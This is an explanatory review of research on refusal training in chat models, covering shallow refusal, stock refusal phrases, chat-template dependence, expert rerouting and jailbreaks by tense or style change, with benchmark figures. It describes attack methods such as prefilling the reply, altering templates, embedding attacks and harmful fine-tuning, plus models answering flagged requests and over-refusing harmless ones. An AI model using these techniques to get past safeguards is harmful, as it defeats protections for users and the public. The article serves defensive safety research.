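# Refusal learned as a template and refusal built into the representations: which kind of safety training is more robust

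## Refusal training, jailbreaks and the claim under test

Refusal training teaches the language model underlying a chat assistant to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. Developers supervise what the model writes, either by training it to imitate refusals written by people or by rewarding its own refusals. This works on most plainly worded requests, but users and researchers have kept finding ways to get harmful answers from trained models. A common diagnosis is that the model has learned the surface features of refusals and of the requests that usually receive them, so a request in an unusual form gets past the training. The corresponding remedy is to target the model's internal state instead of its wording. One could accept the diagnosis but doubt the remedy, and both depend on how a language model works.

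### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next token. Each new token depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written, so a reply will probably go on to refuse if it opens with an apology and to help if it opens with cheerful agreement.

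Between the input and the probabilities lie the layers, a few dozen in most models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the standard description. The model first turns the token at position $i$ into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer $l$ then adds to that vector twice:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

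The attention step (Attn) brings in information from positions 1 to $i$, so a token's vector can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. The second step, a small network called an MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is an activation, also called a representation or hidden state. It consists of the numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what each layer does, and they stay fixed while the activations change with every request. Anyone who has the weights can read and overwrite the activations while the model runs. Many researchers suppose that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, in which case the concept's strength is how far an activation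 lies along that direction. One example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues compute by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones.

Chat software wraps each message in fixed marker tokens, called the chat template, to separate the user's words from the model's. The markers after the user's request matter more than those before it, because attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the later markers can carry information about the request. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested six chat models by replacing activations from harmful requests with activations from harmless ones. Doing this at the markers after the request raised the probability of compliance more than doing it at the words of the request. The researchers call this reliance on the template "template-anchored"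 safety.

The chat template is easily confused with a stock refusal, the formulaic sentence a model writes when it declines a request, because the literature calls both "templates". Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) noticed in *XSTest* that nearly all of GPT-4's outright refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The software adds the chat template to every input, harmless or harmful. Critics who say refusal training teaches a template mean the stock refusal and the cues that trigger it.

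### How training produces refusals

After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Röttger and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that the company had to train later versions to refuse them. Developers have two main methods for training models to refuse, and usually combine them.

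The first is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of a request $x$ and a model answer $y$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each answer more probable. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write out the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. If the answer in the training set is "I cannot help with that", the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to "I" after the request, to "cannot" after "I", and so on to the end.

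Preference training is the second method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies, a scoring model trained on human comparisons rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no scoring model and instead trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse reply, where the better reply to a harmful request is the refusal.

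*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome as a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. The dispute is over whether the model does identify harm. Both methods alter the weights, and with them the activations, but the loss or reward depends only on the output text. A model that registers what the user wants and one that reacts to words like "bomb" would earn the same score if both refused every harmful request in the training set. A representation-level defence includes the activations in the training loss, or checks them while the model runs.

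### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety policy. It differs from prompt injection, in which, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines the term, the model treats text under an attacker's control as instructions. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task formally: given a harmful goal $G$, find a prompt $P$ such that

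$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \mathrm{True}$$

A judge decides whether a reply fulfils the goal. The judge is most often another language model, but it can also be a person or a rule. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. The crudest judge, string matching, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases. It agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and marked 64.2% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, a general model given a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built as a safety filter, missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks. String matching counts a reply as a jailbreak even when it declines in other words or is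 gibberish. This matters a good deal here because some representation-level defences aim to make the model incoherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum reply length, which earlier papers had not standardised, could also shift an ASR based on string matching by up to 30%.

The opposite error is false refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues report that Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, treated "Where can I buy a can of coke?" as a question about drugs. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model fully refused 38% of the safe questions in their test. Any comparison of defences has to report the false refusal rate alongside the ASR, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero.

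Four benchmarks supply most of the requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which measures how often an attack draws out objectionable content such as threats, misinformation or help with cybercrime. HarmBench tests attacks and defences against each other on 510 harmful behaviours under one fixed procedure, and its first run covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench measures attack success on 100 harmful behaviours and pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch defences that react to keywords. XSTest measures false refusal with 250 safe prompts that use words typical of unsafe ones, and includes 200 unsafe prompts as a contrast. All four are old for this field but still in use, and *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used them all.

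### What the attacker can reach

Researchers commonly distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send text and read the answer, from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, adds an intermediate grey-box level for attackers who see limited signals such as token probabilities. Representation-level defences require a finer division of access levels.

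| Access | What the attacker controls | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The wording of the prompt | Any user of a chat service |
| Start of the reply | Also the first words of the model's answer | Anyone running an open-weight model; users of some commercial interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude in 2024 |
| Input embeddings | The vectors that enter the first layer, which need not match any real word | Anyone running an open-weight model |
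| Activations | The vectors between layers, while the model runs | Anyone running an open-weight model |
| Weights | The learned numbers themselves, through further training or direct editing | Holders of an open-weight model; customers of fine-tuning services, in part |

Robustness at one level is weak evidence of robustness at the next. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that disrupts the activations that produce harmful text. The paper first tests an ordinary refusal-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 8.3% of the time, less often than plain harmful requests, which succeeded 12.4% of the time. Controlling the start of the reply raised the rate to 84.9%. Attacks on the input embeddings reached 80.4%, and attacks on the activations 91.2%. A tester with access to text alone would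 have called the model fairly safe. The paper calls the embedding attack unrealistically strong for language models and uses it as a stand-in for the worst case. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but an attacker can carry out the embedding attack on a model whose weights are public.

An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows as well as what they can access. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists knowledge and access separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and it can be carried out through text alone. Chao and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks for testing defences that run alongside a model, because replaying prompts that worked on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on how often attacks could succeed in the worst case. Many published figures for defences are lower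 bounds of this kind.

Commercial services also screen requests and replies with filters outside the model, so an attack success rate (ASR) measured on the model alone does not apply to the product built on it.

### The claim in four premises

Zou and colleagues argue that because refusal training supervises outputs, it gives the model states in which it refuses but leaves the harmful states reachable by an attack that gets past them. They reason that a defence that acts on the representations need not anticipate the attack, because the harmful output has to come from the same internal states whichever prompt elicited it. The full claim combines this argument with the complaint about style.

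1. Refusal training teaches a template.
2. A style change, meaning a rewording that keeps what the request asks for and alters its form, evades the template.
3. The model's internal signal of harm survives the style change.
4. A defence acting on that signal therefore resists the attacks that defeat refusal training.

The first premise covers two habits. A model may refuse because of surface cues in the request, or its refusal may depend on a fixed opening in the reply. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies the cues. Qi and colleagues study the opening by comparing models token by token before and after safety training. Kim and Kim train models on replies that contain the stock refusal, the explanation that usually follows it, or both. The fault may also lie with one training method rather than with refusal training in general. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen,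 Dras and Naseem, 2026) is relevant here because it compares three training methods across three models.

The second premise follows naturally if refusal depends on cues in the request. It follows much less directly if refusal depends on the opening of the reply, because that dependence is mainly a weakness against attackers who control the opening. The direct test is to change only the form of a request and compare the ASR with the rate for the plain wording. Experiments with restyled requests do this, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) examines more broadly whether manipulating a single prompt makes a violating response more likely, for whole systems as well as bare models.

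"Signal of harm" in the third premise could mean that the model represents the request as harmful, or that it is about to refuse. A successful jailbreak prevents refusal by definition, so the premise is only interesting in the first sense. Work on the refusal direction does not establish which of the two it has found, because they nearly always occur together on ordinary prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tries to separate them by comparing activations at different token positions, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for the signal at chat-template markers when the model is already writing a harmful reply.

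A signal that survives every change of style would not establish the fourth premise. An attacker who knows there is a detector inside the model may well try to evade it, and may succeed, whereas someone who rewrites a request as a poem is not trying to evade it. Circuit breakers complicate the inference further because they act on the states that produce harmful text, not on the model's recognition of a harmful request, so they could work even if the third premise is false, or fail even if it is true. The relevant evidence for the fourth premise is how well such defences withstand adaptive attacks at each level of access, and how often they refuse harmless requests.

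## What a model learns from stock refusals

A model that has learned refusal as a template may rely on surface cues in the request or on a fixed opening in its reply. It may also refuse reliably only when the request is formatted with the usual chat template. These behaviors fail under different attacks, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### The wording of the refusal

Kim and Kim tested the effect of wording by changing the form of the training responses and almost nothing else. They started from a public set of safety examples in which 1,922 of 2,163 responses open with a refusal and then explain it. For 256 of these examples, they made several versions of the response: the stock refusal alone (the "statement"), the explanation alone (the "rationale"), and the two together. They kept the harmful requests the same across versions, and the wording of the explanation too,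 as far as grammar allowed. They then fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier training as assistants, on the 256 safety examples plus 1,024 ordinary instructions.

To measure false refusal, a judge model read the replies to harmless XSTest prompts. Replies that sounded helpful but withheld the information counted as refusals. The judge agreed well with human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). To measure safety under attack, Kim and Kim averaged the rate of harmful answers over the adversarial sets HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench.

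| Base model | Harmless prompts answered: statement only | Rationale only | Both | Adversarial prompts answered: statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

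Dropping the stock refusal raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 0.39 to 0.71, and the other three models gained nearly as much. Llama did better still when the training rationales named the requested action and its danger, answering 0.80 of the harmless prompts, against 0.66 when the rationales referred only to "such a request". The rate of harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests stayed at 0.02 on AdvBench and rose only from 0.02 to 0.06 on a second set. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the gap on the second set shrank to 0.02 against 0.00.

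Removing the stock refusal barely changed the rate of harmful answers on the adversarial sets. For Llama, the rate was 0.21 with the phrase and 0.20 without it. So the stock phrase explains false refusals much better than it explains jailbreaks. The rationale seems to matter more for jailbreaks, because Llama and Mistral did clearly worse when they trained on the statement alone. But the rationales were about four times as long as the statements, and the extra training text may account for some of that difference. Kim and Kim ruled out length as the cause of the difference in false refusals by cutting each rationale to its first sentence, which left Llama at 0.74. They ran that check only on plain harmful requests, not on the adversarial sets. The adversarial prompts were also fixed, not adapted to these models.

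Kim and Kim then looked for the mechanism in the model's first word. For each prompt they computed the entropy of the first token of the reply,

$$H_1 = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the reply begins with token $v$. The entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain how to begin. On harmful AdvBench prompts it was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on statement and rationale, and 1.11 for the one trained on rationales alone. One would expect certainty there. But on the harmless XSTest prompts the figures were 0.25 and 0.84, so the model trained with the stock phrase had nearly settled on its opening before a question that only sounded dangerous. The researchers also blanked out the words of each prompt one at a time to see which of them moved the entropy most. By their own inspection of 79 XSTest prompts, the rationale-only model responded mainly to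 meaningful parts of the question in 78 cases. The other model did so in 7. In 48 cases it responded mainly to a risky-sounding word, and in the remaining 24 to words with little content.

The researchers also trained the model to associate a particular word with refusal on purpose. In one set of runs, the stock refusal appeared only in the 51 or so training responses to requests containing a chosen word, such as "shoot", and the other responses gave only the rationale. Llama's answer rate on harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% after this training, but stayed at 88% or above when the refusal was attached to any of the other chosen words. The effect was less specific for "money". Llama's answer rate on harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusal was attached to another word, and to 36% when it was attached to "money" itself.

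A fixed opening that appears only on responses to harmful requests seems to be enough for a model to tie the whole response pattern to surface cues, whatever the opening says. Kim and Kim tested whether the meaning of the refusal matters by putting a polite but empty phrase, "Thank you for asking!", in front of every rationale. Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, much closer to the 39% it answered with the stock refusal than to the 71% without it. The polite phrase had a smaller effect on Qwen.

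An easy remedy would be to vary the phrase. Kim and Kim wrote 15 different refusals, including formal, terse and sympathetic ones, and spread them over the training set. Llama's score rose to 0.55, recovering about half of its loss. Mistral rose from 0.49 to 0.63 and Qwen from 0.37 to 0.43, but Gemma stayed at 0.44. The varied refusals also made some models less safe. Mistral's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 0.01 to 0.10, and Gemma's from 0.01 to 0.06. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the response worked about as well for Llama (0.60) and left its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench at 0.02.

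The pattern held in models of up to 72 billion parameters and with safety sets eight times larger. The experiment shows what a stock phrase can do in a small, controlled fine-tuning run, but it is less clear how much of the effect remains in the assistants that companies release. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the harmless prompts, more than any of the experimental versions, and only 7% of the AdvBench requests. Meta has not published its full recipe, so outsiders can't tell whether its data contained fewer stock refusals or whether other training undid their effect.

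### The opening of the reply

A model can also learn where in a reply the refusal belongs. Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply, and stock refusals make shallow training easy. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then made the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers to the same instructions fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a text continues after an apology, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests by teaching only the apology.

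To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its own base model, token by token, along harmful answers prepared in advance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probability distributions for the next token differ, and it is zero if they are identical. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would have.

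Both standard training methods allow this outcome. People who write example answers do not begin to explain how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through, so supervised fine-tuning contains no such cases. In RLHF the model earns rewards for replies that it writes itself. Once it opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening, and so it never pays a penalty for what would have followed. Qi and colleagues put the point as a factorisation. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token, then

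$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the left side to zero through the first factor alone and leave the second factor at one.

An attacker who writes the start of the reply takes away the model's chance to open with a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. Safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens may also explain why so little fine-tuning is needed to undo refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at those tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a handful of updates.

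Their proposed fix still supervises output text and changes only the examples. Each new example joins a harmful request $x$ to the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, $h_{\le k}$, and then to a refusal $r$, so the model practises turning back:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In half the cases $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the other half it is between 1 and 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$, to keep it from changing elsewhere, and $\alpha$ was 0.2. With 256 such safety examples, the attack success rate with forty tokens supplied fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

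The deeper training also helped against attacks that let the model write the opening of its reply, though less evenly. In one, attackers exploit the randomness in how software picks tokens and hope that some sample misses the apology. The success rate of this attack fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. In another, attackers run an automated search for a string of text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same benchmark. Since the deeper training stopped only about half of these search attacks, shallow training is probably not the whole reason they work.

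Qi and colleagues tried the reverse experiment as well, and protected the first tokens during later fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the usual training signal at token $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model makes a token more probable than the original chat model did. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner, and the researchers set $\beta_t$ high for the first five tokens and low for the rest. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then gave an ASR of 4.6% on Llama 2, against 88.9% with the ordinary loss. This is good evidence that the refusals of these models depended on their first few tokens. As a defence it suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service and controls the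 loss. Someone who holds the weights can simply use another loss.

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, and training methods have since changed. In the more recent *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether the order of the training examples affects how deep the training goes. They used DPO to train versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training others had removed. They sorted the training pairs from easy to hard by whether the model's own answer before training was closer to the safe reply or the unsafe one, then trained in three stages of increasing difficulty. DPO keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, and after each stage the researchers replaced that copy with the current model.

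They measured depth by how much less probable training had made each token of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(t)}{p_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the unsafe reply before and after safety training, given the request and the earlier tokens. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, well past any apology, $\delta$ rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version. With natural logarithms, 3.3 means that a typical unsafe token had become about 27 times less probable. So even standard DPO had some effect deep in the reply, which makes sense because its loss includes the probability of the whole unsafe reply as well as that of a refusal.

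The models' behaviour also improved, though by less than the rise in $\delta$ might suggest. When the attacker supplied the start of the reply, the ASR fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi. Across five kinds of attack, the average ASR fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, while false refusals on XSTest stayed at or near zero. Kumar and colleagues supervised only output text, so shallow refusal is a common but not inevitable result of supervising outputs, though 15% to 29% of attempts with a supplied opening still succeeded.

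### The chat template

During safety training, every request is wrapped in the same marker tokens, so the markers could come to help trigger refusals. An experiment by Leong, Yin and colleagues with transplanted activations suggested this happens, since the markers after the request mattered more than the words of the request itself. A simpler test is to change the template and check whether the model still refuses.

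*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 and 2024 with the chat template's markers removed. Refusals weakened in all five models whose template could be altered. According to a safety classifier, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 0.0% of the time with the template and 50.0% without it. The rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9% for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.0% to 12.7% for Llama 2. The study's other attacks supply the start of the reply, so they belong in the discussion of shallow refusal.

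Jiang and colleagues' test of replacing the template with another model's is more informative. The two Llama models refused almost as often as before, complying with at most 3.3% of the requests. Mistral refused more often inside a foreign template than inside its own. Vicuna, an early open chat model, complied with 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 with 77.7%. For these two, a foreign template weakened refusals about as much as having no template, as one would expect if their refusals depended on the exact marker tokens. The Llama models and Mistral may have learned to recognize more generally that one speaker's turn has ended and the assistant's has begun. Without any markers, a model may treat the request as text to continue, as it did in pretraining, and would then stop behaving as an assistant, which includes refusing.

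Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, kept the template but made a trivial change to it. They report that six of eight open models then refused less often, though by very different amounts. Vicuna-7B went from answering 3% of harmful requests to answering all of them, and Mistral-7B went from 21% to 58%. Falcon-7B already answered 73% before the change, so it had few refusals left to lose, and MPT-7B moved only from 15% to 21%. Llama 2 did not change, and Llama 3 reached 3%. The researchers scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, a crude method, but a check by hand agreed with it on 74 of 80 outputs.

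Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining. In ordinary text the altered ending tends to come before a list, and the affected models often began a list where they would otherwise have apologised. This weakness in the template therefore acts by changing how the reply opens, so the two habits are less separate than they first appear. The version of Vicuna in the test is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so it shares its pretraining with the model that the altered ending did not affect at all. The fragility must therefore come from the later training, and better training can avoid it.

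Training on altered templates can also remove this vulnerability. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of their own attacks, its rate of harmful answers when the template markers were missing fell from 40.4% to zero. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. They call that loss significant, and it may be, but it seems small compared with the gain in safety.

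Dependence on the template matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can alter the template. A hosted service normally adds the template's markers itself, so Jiang and colleagues could not try the altered templates on Gemini or Claude. This dependence matters little for changes of style, because rewriting a request as a poem and typing it into a chat window leaves the template intact.

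### Safety gained by rerouting

Mixture-of-experts models allow another shortcut, inside the network. Each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If certain experts produce most of the harmful answers, fine-tuning on refusals could correct those experts or train the router to send harmful requests to other experts. The loss on the output text would be the same either way.

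Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a way to tell these apart. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE, a small open model, used while reading jailbreak prompts. Then they gave the model ordinary safety fine-tuning, forced it to use the original routing while reading the same prompts, and left the routing unconstrained while it wrote its reply.

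| Kind of jailbreak | Harmless replies, original model | After ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, original routing restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text (FlipAttack) | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Restoring the routing undid between half and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the attack. The rest survived, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning partly repairs the experts. They also found that jailbreak prompts activated the suspect experts 15 to 18% less often after ordinary fine-tuning, which fits the view that much of the improvement came from changed routing.

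Their alternative keeps the routing fixed and trains only the suspect experts, using refusals in varied wording so that the experts do not memorise one formula. A separate step then trains the router to treat a jailbreak prompt like the plain version of the same request. When the original routing was restored, this model still gave harmless replies 94 to 96% of the time. An attack designed to steer around the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against this model and 60% of the time against the ordinary fine-tuned model.

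The restoration test is somewhat biased towards the new method, because that method barely changes the routing and so restoring the old routing has little effect. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the routing five to nine times as much, so some of the collapse could come from running the network with routing that no longer fits it. The researchers ran another test that avoids this problem. When they restored the original weights in only the repaired experts, the share of harmless replies fell from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 0.92. So the harmful behaviour was located in identifiable experts, and ordinary fine-tuning had left much of it there.

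This is a template in a looser sense than a stock phrase, but it supports the critics' general suspicion that a model can pass a test of its outputs while whatever produces the harmful ones stays largely intact.

### Training on reasons instead of refusals

Defenders of output training can reply that the problem is the text developers have chosen to train on. Some developers now train a model to reason through a written safety policy and decide how it applies to the request before answering. This training need not teach a template, because the right reasoning differs from one request to the next. To predict a sentence about the harms of counterfeiting, for example, a model has to identify what the request is about, and detecting a worrying word is not enough for that.

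The results on request-specific rationales fit this argument well. The more specifically the training text addressed the request, the better the model separated dangerous questions from ones that merely sounded dangerous. Kim and Kim also cite FalseReject, a 2025 dataset that uses structured reasoning to reduce false refusals. But a rationale differs from reasoning over a policy because it comes after the decision and justifies it to the user. All 256 safety examples refuse the request, and none includes a policy or weighs exceptions. Training on a policy would presumably include borderline requests that the policy allows, which might teach the distinction better, but the rationale experiment can't show whether it does.

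Putting the polite phrase in front of the rationales brought back most of Llama's false refusals, although the reasons after it were unchanged. A developer whose training examples always begin their reasoning with the same sentence, such as one naming the relevant section of the policy, could therefore teach the model a new template through the very rationales meant to prevent one.

Asking for reasoning at test time did not help either. When Kim and Kim added an instruction to think step by step to every test prompt, the Llama model trained on statement and rationale answered 41% of the harmless prompts, up from 39%. These were small models without training in extended reasoning, so a modern reasoning model might respond differently.

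The case for training on reasons is weaker for jailbreaks. Llama answered a quarter of the HarmBench requests after training on rationales alone, exactly as many as when the stock refusal came first. Reasoning over a policy is output text, like the apology it replaces, so an attacker who can write the first words of a reply can probably write the first words of the reasoning too. The model would then continue the attacker's argument for compliance.

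## What happens when a harmful request changes style

Most published tests of whether a change of style evades refusal training alter more than the form of the request.

### What counts as a change of style

Let $x$ be a harmful request and $s(x)$ a rewording of it. The rewording is a pure style change if a full answer to one is also a full answer to the other, and if it tells the model nothing new about who is asking or why. The effect of the style is then the difference in ASR,

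$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(s(x)) - \mathrm{ASR}(x)$$

with the same judge, the same goal and the same number of attempts on both sides.

Few of the rewordings in the literature fully meet this definition. "How do burglars pick locks?" and "How did burglars pick locks?" differ by one word, but a history of burglary answers only the second. A frightened tone suggests that the user wants protection. A metaphor can hide what the request is about. Asking for the answer as a poem changes what is requested, and a harmful poem is usually less useful than harmful instructions.

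If a rewording changes what the user seems to want, it is harder to test whether refusal depends on a template, because even a model that understood every request perfectly might answer the reworded version more often. A judge that scores replies against the original goal can show that the model gave a harmful answer, but not that surface cues were the reason.

### Changing the tense

In the best-known test, from July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench in the past tense and, separately, in the future tense (*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*). They tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The success rates for some of the models, as judged by GPT-4, were as follows.

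| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically against automated search attacks, did worst of all. Allowing 20 attempts inflates these figures, but a single past-tense attempt still succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. With Llama-3-70B as a stricter judge, the 20-attempt success rate was 65% instead of 88% on GPT-4o, and 25% instead of 53% on Claude.

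Some of the results fit the idea that these models relied on surface cues. The attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking and fraud, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which would be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

Other details suggest that the models responded to a change in meaning. Putting requests in the future tense also changes their form, but it worked much less well, possibly because a question about history seems more innocent than one about a plan. The researchers also acknowledge that the training data may simply have contained more harmful requests in the future tense. The o1 models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, often flagged a request as potentially harmful in their reasoning summaries, then answered because it concerned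 the past. This looks more like misjudging a risk the model had detected than failing to recognise an unfamiliar phrasing. Their answers were also often vaguer than an attacker would want, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

### Taking the style away

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) did the opposite, removing style from requests that already had some. They noticed that most benchmark requests consist of a harmful subject and a wrapper such as "create a list of". GPT-4o cut each request down to its subject, using only words already in the request, and a second model checked the result. The researchers dropped the 4% of requests from which GPT-4o had removed nothing. They then tested 36 models from seven families on the remaining 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, with and without the style patterns.

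The attack success rate (ASR) was higher with the style pattern in 32 of the 36 models. The researchers call this difference "ASR inflation". It was largest in the Mistral models and small or negative in the Llama and Gemma models. It was not significantly related to a model's size or release date. The results were similar with two other judge models.

The shortened requests do not always mean the same thing as the originals, though. One request for a script that exploits software flaws became an instruction to exploit them. Another lost the condition that the user has no specialised tools. Some were reduced to a bare noun phrase, which doesn't specify a task, so a model can respond harmlessly without refusing. Some of the measured inflation could therefore come from adding a request where there was none.

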